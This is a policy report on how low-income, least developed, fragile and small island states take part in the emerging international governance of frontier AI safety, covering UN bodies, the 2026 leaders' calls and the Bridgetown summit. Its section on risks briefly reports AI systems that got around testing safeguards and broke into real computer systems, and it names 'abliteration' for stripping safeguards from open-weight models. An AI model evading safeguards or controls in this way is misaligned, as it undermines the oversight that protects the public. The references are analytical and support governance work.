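# Low-Capacity States in the Governance of Frontier AI Safety

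## Low-capacity states and the bodies that govern frontier AI risk

A low-capacity state is one whose government lacks the staff, money, skills or territorial control to do much of what international rules require. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. Since 2023, governments, mostly rich or technically strong ones, have been building a safety regime for these models, meaning the international rules, bodies and practices through which states manage the risks. Low-capacity states make no frontier models and have written little of the regime, but they are still exposed to the models' effects, and some of the new bodies are open to them. What they can contribute to and gain from these bodies depends on the state and on each body's powers.

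### Four overlapping groups of countries

No official list of low-capacity states exists. Diplomats and aid agencies use four related categories, each designed for some other purpose, and a country can belong to all four or to none.

The World Bank sorts economies every July by gross national income per person. For the year to June 2027, it classes a country as low-income if that figure was $1,175 or less in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The July list has 25 such economies, according to *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). Income per person is a rough guide to what a government can do, and it sometimes changes when the government's capacity has not. Togo left the group in July 2026 chiefly because a census had cut its estimated population by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

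Least developed countries (LDCs) are a United Nations category based on more than income. To join, a country must meet three thresholds in the same review, which a UN committee holds every three years. The United Nations' *Identification of Eligible Countries* lists the thresholds from the 2024 review: income of $1,088 or less per person, a score of 60 or below on an index of human assets (health and schooling), and a score of 36 or above on an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. The committee also considers the government's views. After Laos left the list on 24 November 2026, 43 countries remained, 13 of them in the process of leaving, according to the WTO (2026).

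LDCs get duty-free access to European markets, which they stand to lose when they leave the category. Bangladesh was due to leave on the same day as Laos, but it asked for more time, and the General Assembly gave it until November 2029. Nepal also got three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). LDC status is therefore partly negotiated. Many LDCs, including Bangladesh, are no longer low-income.

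A fragile state is one whose government cannot reliably perform basic functions because of conflict or weak institutions. Until June 2026 the World Bank kept a single list of fragile states. It now publishes two, described in *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence*. One covers countries where organised political violence is widespread, and the other covers countries that score badly on the Bank's own ratings of policy and administration. The last single list, the World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, had 37 states and one territory. It included 17 of today's 25 low-income countries. It also included Nigeria and Ukraine, which are not low-income, and ten small island states that were not at war but qualified because their institutions were weak.

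Small island developing states (SIDS) are a UN grouping of 39 states and 18 associate members of the UN's regional commissions. Together they have about 65 million people, slightly under 1% of the world's population, according to the United Nations' *About Small Island Developing States*. Members do not have to be poor. The membership list, the United Nations' *Small Island Developing States*, includes Singapore as well as Tuvalu, and only seven of the 39 states are also LDCs.

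Seven countries show how little the groups coincide:

| Country | Low-income (July 2026) | LDC | On the last single fragile list | Small island state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ethiopia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sierra Leone | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tuvalu | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nigeria | no | no | yes | no |
| Barbados | no | no | no | yes |
| Kenya | no | no | no | no |

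Barbados is small but not poor. The World Bank classified it as high-income for the year to June 2026, and no country moved down in the following update. Barbados is short of staff, because its small civil service has to cover every treaty that a large one does. Ethiopia, by contrast, has well over 100 million inhabitants and an experienced diplomatic service, but it is poor and has had armed conflict on its own territory. Kenya, which speeches about the "Global South" often mention alongside Ethiopia, is a lower-middle-income country and falls into none of the four groups.

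None of the columns measures whether a government employs anyone who can interpret an evaluation (a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves). Kenya may well be a low-capacity state for that purpose, while Singapore is not one for any purpose relevant here. It is safer to ask whether a particular government could do what a particular rule requires.

### Frontier AI and its risks

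A general-purpose AI model can write software, translate, summarise a court file and answer medical questions. Frontier models are the best current ones, and they become cheap within a year. Companies run most general-purpose models in their own data centres and sell access over the internet. Some are open-weight, which means that anyone may download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

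Governments find it easiest to agree on the risk of deliberate misuse. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. A model that can guide a student through laboratory work might also guide someone trying to make a pathogen. A tax office with old software and two technicians is an easy target for criminals, and an epidemic can spread to a country that has no AI industry.

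Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they fail to correct or stop it. In the extreme case, nobody can shut the system down. Much milder cases have already happened. The leaders who signed a joint call in September 2026 pointed to recent systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world computer systems. These cases show that containment can fail even at companies with far more engineers than most governments have.

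AI accidents can happen without a malicious user or a misaligned model. A model might confidently tell a nurse the wrong dose, or a software agent might delete a land registry while trying to clean it up. When many hospitals and ministries depend on the same few models, one fault can affect all of them in the same week.

Concentration of power is a slower danger. A company, a government or the two together could use control of the most capable systems to gain economic, military and political leverage over everyone else. The intergovernmental texts of 2026 give this risk the least attention of the four, although a country that buys all its AI from abroad has obvious reason to care about it.

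### Who does which job

A regime for managing such risks has to assess the evidence, set standards, test models, share warnings, verify that companies and governments keep their promises, and support those who lack the means to take part. As of December 2026, assessment is working well, but verification has hardly begun.

Two bodies assess evidence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report reviews research on what advanced models can do and what might go wrong, but does not recommend policies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit, though it excludes military AI. The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026, with Bengio as one of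 two co-chairs. The Panel reports each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add short briefs on subjects it chooses. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

The Panel offers a modest benefit to governments without their own AI experts, because every member state gets the same assessment at the same time. A delegate from Malawi can cite it against a delegate from a country with a national laboratory. But the assessment may not cover the questions that Malawi would have asked.

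The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue is open to all member states, companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its next session is due in New York in 2027. The United Nations' page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists proposed themes that include safe and trustworthy AI and the gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access to AI applications. That makes the Dialogue the natural place to discuss support for low-capacity states. However, it has no regulatory or enforcement powers, and exchanging practices there does not by itself fund the equipment or staff these states need.

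Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (some now have "security" in their names instead of "safety"). In 2024 a group of them formed an international network, which has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods so that test results are roughly comparable across countries. The network cannot order a company to hand over a model. A government with no institute has little to contribute to its technical work.

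Standards have come mostly from the summits. After Bletchley, governments met in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. These meetings produce declarations and sometimes promises from companies. At Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would handle severe risks. The Paris meeting was supposed to continue the safety work begun at Bletchley but promoted the technology instead, a change criticised in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. A state that had used scarce time to prepare for a meeting on safety would have prepared for the wrong agenda.

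### The leaders' calls of autumn 2026

Safety came back to the top of the agenda through two short texts, both from outside the summit series.

Finland and Norway led the earlier call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026. Its first signatories were 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, and it remained open for others to endorse. None of the 20 countries was a low-income country or an LDC, though Kenya came closest.

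The Call recommends that companies develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge it. It recommends that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. UN member states should, it says, build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

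That last request, for leaders to explore an institution able to support verification, suggests that the regime still lacks one. For low-capacity states, the clause on access for all regions matters more in the near term, though the Call specifies no funding amount or provider. The Call comes closest to addressing the concentration of power in a brief warning against widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI.

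Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in Paris. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government (Government.nl) published the same wording with a list of signatories as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google. Neither the United States nor China signed. Sierra Leone did, and it was the only low-income country to sign either text.

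The signatories of the Paris Call commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattack, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They also commit to publishing their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to creating a shared repository that anyone can consult.

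The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, even while it is still in training or used only in-house. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

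The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories want rapid alert systems that build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents, and a common way of classifying what goes wrong. Governments also promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Much of this is more specific than the September text, but it is often softer where it would limit what companies can do. The Finnish-Norwegian text called for mandatory testing before release, while in Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories' commitment on an international body to handle incident reports went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the document lacks teeth.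 That judgment is hard to dispute, because the text has no deadlines, no secretariat to follow up and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing.

A low-capacity state has another reason to read the Paris Call carefully, since it sets the same commitments for every signatory regardless of means. Sierra Leone takes on the same commitments as the United Kingdom, which has one of the best-known AI testing institutes, and the text does not require richer signatories to help poorer ones. Sierra Leone would still benefit from parts of the Call, especially the repository and the alerts, if they are created.

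As of early December 2026, none of these bodies or texts can legally require a state or company to do anything about a frontier model. The resolution set up the Panel and the Dialogue for learning and discussion. The summit declarations and the autumn calls are political promises, and the scientific reports are advice. Binding rules on AI exist elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the largest models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not set up any testing of frontier models.

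Poor countries have a seat by right in the UN bodies, but these bodies do not write rules. Smaller groups do the drafting and testing, and poor countries enter them by invitation or with expertise they seldom have. Non-binding declarations are still useful to these governments, because they can sign one they cannot carry out without breaking any law. For the same reason, a signature is little evidence that a state is taking part in any serious sense.

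### Four tests of meaningful participation

Participation is meaningful when it passes four tests. They are separate, and a state can pass any one of them while it fails another.

Prepared attendance means that the state sends someone who has authority to speak, has read the papers, and knows what the government at home wants. Influence on outcomes means that the result differs, in some way the state sought, from what it would have been without that state. Ability to implement means that the government can carry out what it agreed to, with its own means or with help that has actually arrived. The remaining test is whether the benefits of taking part justify the money and, usually more important, the working time of the state's few qualified officials. Only benefits that the state would have missed by staying at home count.

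Suppose Oriba is a low-income country of nine million people, on the UN's list of least developed countries. One official in its digital ministry follows AI, and she also runs the computer emergency response team. Twenty governments are about to sign a declaration, similar to the Paris Call, that commits them to report serious AI incidents to one another, protect whistleblowers and publish the results of their tests on models.

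She gets the draft three weeks ahead, consults the central bank and the health ministry, and travels with a written position that her minister has approved. Oriba has passed the test of prepared attendance, and many larger countries would not have done as well.

She asks that alerts go to all signatories at the same time and that testers try the models in languages spoken in Oriba. But six governments and four companies had settled the declaration's wording a month earlier. The chair thanks her warmly but the text stays the same, so Oriba's only effect on the declaration is its name in the list of signatories.

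Oriba has no law that protects whistleblowers and nobody who could test a model. Its emergency team works only during office hours. Two years later, it has reported no AI incidents, and the other signatories cannot tell whether none occurred or nobody was looking for them.

Signing gave Oriba a place on the alert list, which brought eleven alerts in the first year. The test results are public, so Oriba could have read them without signing. Four of the alerts concerned software that no office in Oriba uses, and the other seven sat in an inbox because the one person who understood them was abroad at the follow-up meetings. Oriba spent $14,000 on travel and two months of her time, and in those two months the health ministry put its new patient records online without a security check.

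A donor could have changed most of this by paying for three more people on the emergency team. Someone would have acted on the seven alerts and looked at the patient records, and Oriba could have begun to report its own incidents under the declaration, though it would still have changed none of the declaration's wording.

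## Who takes part today and with what effect

The best-known count of who takes part in governing AI is still the one in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report that the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published in September 2024. The body, a group of experts convened by Secretary-General António Guterres, checked which member states had joined each of seven initiatives from outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, ministerial texts from the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

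The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group. Rwanda, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, was the only low-income country that had joined any of the seven.

The count of 118 shows that by mid-2024 most poor countries had played no part in the texts on which later AI diplomacy built, but it is a limited measure of participation. The G7 and the G20 choose their own members, so Malawi could not have joined either however well it prepared, whereas any government may ask to adhere to the OECD's principles. The count leaves out the UN's own bodies and regional ones such as the African Union, where many of the 118 do discuss AI. It also treats a signature as participation, although a state can sign without having prepared or influenced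 anything.

### The technical bodies

Poor countries take part least in the most technical work. The international network of AI safety institutes had ten founding members in November 2024, nine countries and the European Union. Kenya was the only African member, and none was a low-income country. In practice, a government needs a testing body, or firm plans for one, before it has methods to compare with those of other members.

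The International AI Safety Report had somewhat broader participation. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 countries nominated experts to an advisory panel. The African nominees came from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and Rwanda was again the only low-income country. Nominees commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers controlled the content. The published report lists the nominees without attributing any passage to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Rwanda's expert changed the text.

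Rwanda appears again in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the British government's list of participants at the Seoul summit, as the only African government among the 20 named. Hosts who want a low-income country to attend probably invite one they know will send someone prepared. That is to Rwanda's credit, but one government then stands in for some two dozen other low-income countries with different problems, none of which chose it to represent them.

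The 2025 Global Index for AI Safety compares how ready 40 countries are to manage AI risks, which leaves around 150 UN members without a score. A donor who used the index to decide where help was most needed would be choosing only among the countries already studied.

### The Scientific Panel

The UN's Scientific Panel is more open, at least by nationality. The resolution that created it allows no more than two of its 40 members to share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can each have at most two seats. The members include experts from Uganda and Ethiopia, both least developed countries.

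These experts do not represent their governments, so Uganda, for example, cannot instruct the Ugandan member. They applied as individuals through an open call, Guterres picked 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. A government that disliked the balance of the list could only have voted against all 40.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no vote. Some probably had nobody free to attend, a common problem for small missions when several meetings run at once. Others may have stayed away on purpose or lost their vote over unpaid dues. Because the total combines these cases, it does not show how many states were too weak to take part.

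Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution. Costa Rica is a small country that influenced the Panel's design, but it is not poor.

On 22 November 2026 the Panel published a short brief on capacity-building that addresses the concerns of low-income countries more closely than most of what these bodies have produced. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, the brief stresses the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fall short or are unsafe. Models still do much worse in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. The brief came out on the eve of a summit in Barbados on the same subject, so Guterres and the Barbadian hosts are at least as likely to have prompted it as the African members.

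### Signatures on the two leaders' calls

Both of the calls that leaders launched in autumn 2026 gained signatories quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | not yet launched |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | not yet launched |
| 9 November | no new count | 9 governments and 9 companies |
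| 20 November | 32 states and the European Commission | 17 states and 10 AI developers |
| 23 November | no new count | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders |

Sierra Leone was the only low-income country among the first signatories of either text, and one of nine governments in Paris. One in nine is close to the share of low-income countries in the UN, but the numbers are too small for this to mean much. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) attributes the totals for 20 November to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies. It does not list the later signatories, so the breakdown by income covers only the first ones.

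The two sponsors of the September call seem to have started with their neighbours. The launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands straight after the sponsors. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a day later the list also included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

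Those absences had nothing to do with capacity. That same week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. France launched a rival text seven weeks later. France and Malawi both appear as non-signatories in a table, but the French government had decided not to sign, while Malawi's may never have been asked.

There is also little sign that the poorer signatories changed the wording. The September text's clause on giving every region access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluations is the kind of provision Kenya would have wanted, but no public record shows who proposed it. The evidence that Sierra Leone influenced the text is weaker still. Negotiators from least developed countries routinely ask for financial support or extra time to comply, and the Paris Call offers its signatories neither. Either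 Sierra Leone asked for these and did not get them, or it joined after the drafting was finished.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Attendance was much less of a problem at the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) reports that delegations came from 170 countries, along with companies and civil society. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

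The UN gave some of the visible posts to smaller countries. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, whom the United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* (2026) lists alongside the prime minister of Luxembourg. The resolution behind the Dialogue reserves one co-chair post for a developing country. El Salvador is a developing country, but it is well above the low-income threshold. A joint secretariat drawn from the UN system supported the co-chairs. The heads of the UN's telecommunications agency and of UNESCO joined Guterres on stage as part of the secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening plenary.

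Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. This cannot be literally true, because every member state sits in the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024 and 2025. He probably meant international initiatives of the kind the Advisory Body had counted, and 111 is close to its figure of 118, but he gave no method. If so, about two-thirds of the delegations in Geneva were new to AI diplomacy, a large change from Seoul, where 20 governments took part.

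A newcomer could not do much in two days. Three-minute speeches from each of the 170 delegations would have taken eight and a half hours, and companies, scientists and civil society groups also wanted time.

The session heard the Panel's first assessment of the evidence. The co-chairs then wrote a summary themselves, so no state had to accept it and none is bound by it. A delegation can get a point into such a document far more easily than into a treaty because no rival has to agree, but including it commits no state to act on it. The session took no decision on frontier AI, so no such decision can be attributed to a low-income state.

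Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who helped run the Geneva meeting, called it an important first step and said the participants had found some common ground. Their list of next steps is more revealing than their assessment because it consists largely of things the first session lacked.

They want a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue's negotiations before the next session, due in May 2027. They write that the scientists studying AI's risks and the diplomats deciding what to do about them are currently "working on separate tracks". This is a nuisance for a ministry with its own AI experts, but a delegation without any has to work out for itself, during the discussion, which findings in a long scientific report bear on the sentence being discussed.

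They also ask for a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for participation by governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money. The fund would help with only part of prepared attendance. For the imaginary country of Oriba, it would have covered the $14,000 in travel but not the two months of its official's time, which was the larger burden.

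Their proposal for a common baseline on safety is harder to judge. They would assemble it from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the commitments companies made in Seoul, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and technical standards. A small ministry would gain a great deal from this because it could adopt a ready-made baseline and assign its few staff to local rules, as Costa Rica did when it based its national AI strategy on international frameworks.

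UNESCO's recommendation is the only one of the political texts that nearly all states helped adopt. The others came from rich countries, companies, or both. A baseline built mainly from those other texts would preserve the choices of the governments present in 2019 or 2024, and the newcomers at Geneva would be implementing standards they had not discussed. That may still be a fair trade-off for a country with one AI official. It would be fairer if the UN reopened the parts that matter most to the newcomers, such as the languages in which developers must test their models.

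Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest a further step that would need fewer people. A small group of countries would run supervised trials of AI systems across borders and publish what they learn, much as financial regulators already do. A low-capacity state could read the results without joining, but other countries would then choose which systems and conditions to test.

### Why Barbados hosted a safety summit

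Four months after Geneva, on 23 November 2026, the UN and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The UN's stated aim was to close the gap between how fast the risks are growing and how well many countries can respond. Gill wanted to build on that year's General Assembly, where 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017.

Gill cited the World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 to show how wide the gap was. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, Global Issues reported. Most of the 25 low-income countries therefore have no team to call when a system fails or someone attacks it.

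Barbados has no frontier AI industry to protect, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, was already well known for campaigning to change how international lenders treat vulnerable countries. Mottley said that small states seldom get a say in rules that affect them, allAfrica reported. She also argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a state that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report. At the summit she called for companies to pay for damage done by their AI agents and for governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency.

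The date suited Guterres because his term ends on 31 December and Bridgetown was among his last chances to present a proposal to governments. He had been speaking about AI more often as his departure approached.

### Who came to Bridgetown

Three days beforehand, the UN expected about 150 participants, some in person and some online. 谭 reported that more than 250 attended, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. This figure cannot be compared with Geneva's 170 countries because it is a count of people, and 250 people can attend a summit without most governments being represented.

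The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. Smith said AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread more quickly, above all in the global South.

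Those two aims conflict less than they might seem to. A clinic without AI tools cannot be harmed by a faulty one, but it also misses the benefits, and its government learns nothing about how such tools fail there. The organisers put both concerns on the programme, which included a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. They left out military uses of AI, although Guterres repeated in his remarks that he supports a ban on autonomous weapons.

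### The Call to Action and Guterres's one-year deadline

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It asks governments, companies, lenders and charitable foundations to spend more on AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing and responding to AI risks, particularly in the global South, and shared regional pools of computing power.

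On frontier AI itself, the participants mostly supported work that others had begun. Mottley said the participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The summit's own contribution was the demand for investment, which the September and November texts had lacked.

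Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Grenada Chronicle. The framework would be open to all countries and backed by independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country implement these measures.

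That last element would be directly relevant to the test of ability to implement, and the Paris Call has no equivalent. Guterres did not say who would have to provide the support.

How much he was asking for is less clear than the deadline suggests. In closing remarks to reporters, he called on states to "begin discussions" on the framework, which a single meeting would satisfy. Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. He described it as something countries could use to build up their own arrangements for AI safety. A framework of that kind might be finished in a year, because no parliament would need to ratify it. But frontier developers could ignore it wherever national law did not require them to follow it.

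### What the summit left open

The meeting produced no negotiated outcome, and the organisers had not planned one. The Call to Action is an appeal and places no duties on the states whose officials attended. News reports from the day mention no money pledged, no group appointed to draft the framework and no agreement on who would carry out the independent oversight. Guterres leaves office almost eleven months before the deadline, so he could not promise to see the work through. He said he would advise his successor, whom member states had not yet chosen, to take up the control of AI.

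The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier AI, did not publicly push for the plan. The UN's coverage mentions no commitment by either country. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported on the summit in Chinese and English without describing a Chinese position. Grenada Chronicle published the view that international regulation looked distant while the two countries compete for the lead in AI. In September, President Donald Trump had hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct, which hardly suggests support for independent international oversight.

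Barbados influenced the summit. It helped choose the subject, its prime minister shared the platform with the Secretary-General, and the final appeal put funding for capacity ahead of rules for models. Neither Rwanda nor Sierra Leone has demonstrated as much influence in any of the other bodies. But Barbados is a high-income country with a famous leader, and it had the UN as co-host. The governments of Guinea-Bissau and Sierra Leone have none of these advantages. The public record does not tie any passage in Guterres's proposal, or in the Call to Action as reported, to a low-income state.

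The Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027 is the next meeting of the UN's AI process open to every member state, halfway through the year that Guterres set. A low-income government that wants its own clause in the framework would need to have the wording ready by then, and some larger countries willing to support it.

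## When a safety regime needs every state and when a few are enough

Larger countries have more reason to back a low-income government's clause if that government's conduct affects their own safety. Whether it does depends on the task. A handful of states could limit the training of frontier models, but stopping criminals from misusing a model that anyone can download takes many more.

### Sum, smallest effort and largest effort

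Protection from a dangerous technology is often a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each government therefore has a reason to let others do the work. How much harm this does depends on how the governments' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways efforts can combine, and Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, later sorted global problems along the same lines. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states, and X is the protection they all get.

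| What counts | Formula | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases | Securing computers that criminals could hijack for AI-assisted attacks |
| The smallest effort (weakest link) | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping a dangerous biological design tool off the internet |
| The largest effort (best shot) | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable test for deception by a model |

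The older examples come from Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary on the climate talks in Bali. Somalia was the decisive country for smallpox because it had the last endemic case, in 1977. Eradication depended on isolating one patient and vaccinating his contacts, and Somalia had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and the commentary expresses doubt that eradication would succeed today. *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book, infers that every country has some reason to help keep the others stable.

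Hirshleifer showed that states shirk least when the smallest effort decides the outcome. A state that cuts its effort in such a weakest-link problem also cuts its own protection, so it cannot free ride on others. In a best-shot problem, each state can wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments, finding that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. But a low-capacity state may be unable to do its part even when it is willing.

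Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* adds the cost of effort to the model. Each member benefits if the system holds but bears the cost of its own effort, so it stops adding effort once the extra safety is no longer worth the cost. Under the weakest-link rule, no member makes more effort than the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, because any extra effort would be wasted. If all members value success equally, the level of safety depends on the highest cost in the group, whereas the best level for the group as a whole depends on the average cost.

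Suppose, for example, that the chance of success is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the smallest effort made by any of four states, and that success is worth 1 to each of them. Effort costs three of them 0.1 per unit and the fourth, which has few trained officials, 0.5. If each state acts in its own interest, they all stop where e⁻ˣ = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of success. The group does best where e⁻ˣ equals the average cost, 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Moving there would lose the fourth state about 0.16 and gain each of the others about 0.21, so the three could compensate it in full and keep most of their gain. Without compensation, the extra effort would be against the fourth state's interest, even if it had signed a promise to make it.

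### Limits on training depend on a few states

A limit on frontier training might cap the size of training runs or require companies to pass a test before starting one. It needs the cooperation of the few states that host the chips and the developers.

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. The Chinese figures are less certain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch's earlier data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about them.

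Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database, attributes nearly all the compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

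At the other end are countries with no meaningful AI compute. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud services that labelled these countries the "Compute Desert", separate from a "Compute South" that can run models but has too little capacity to develop them. Most low-income countries are probably in the Compute Desert.

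The location of a data centre does not settle who controls it. Customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, so a developer in one country may train its model in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a firm has its headquarters and where the work takes place. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but finds only one on Swiss soil. Vietnam hosts four, while its own firms hold one. Switzerland can therefore regulate the companies, while Vietnam can regulate the sites. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the only low-income country among the 47 profiled. Its cobalt matters to hardware makers, but controlling a mine gives a government no practical say over how a company in California trains a model.

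The United States and China could limit almost all frontier training if they agreed to. Guinea-Bissau's consent would make no measurable difference today.

### Where data centres could move

Companies might respond to strict rules by moving to countries with lax ones, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners, compares this to the way rich countries shipped toxic waste to poor ones in the 1980s and 1990s, until the Basel Convention began to control the trade. The report gives no example of an AI company that has moved for this reason.

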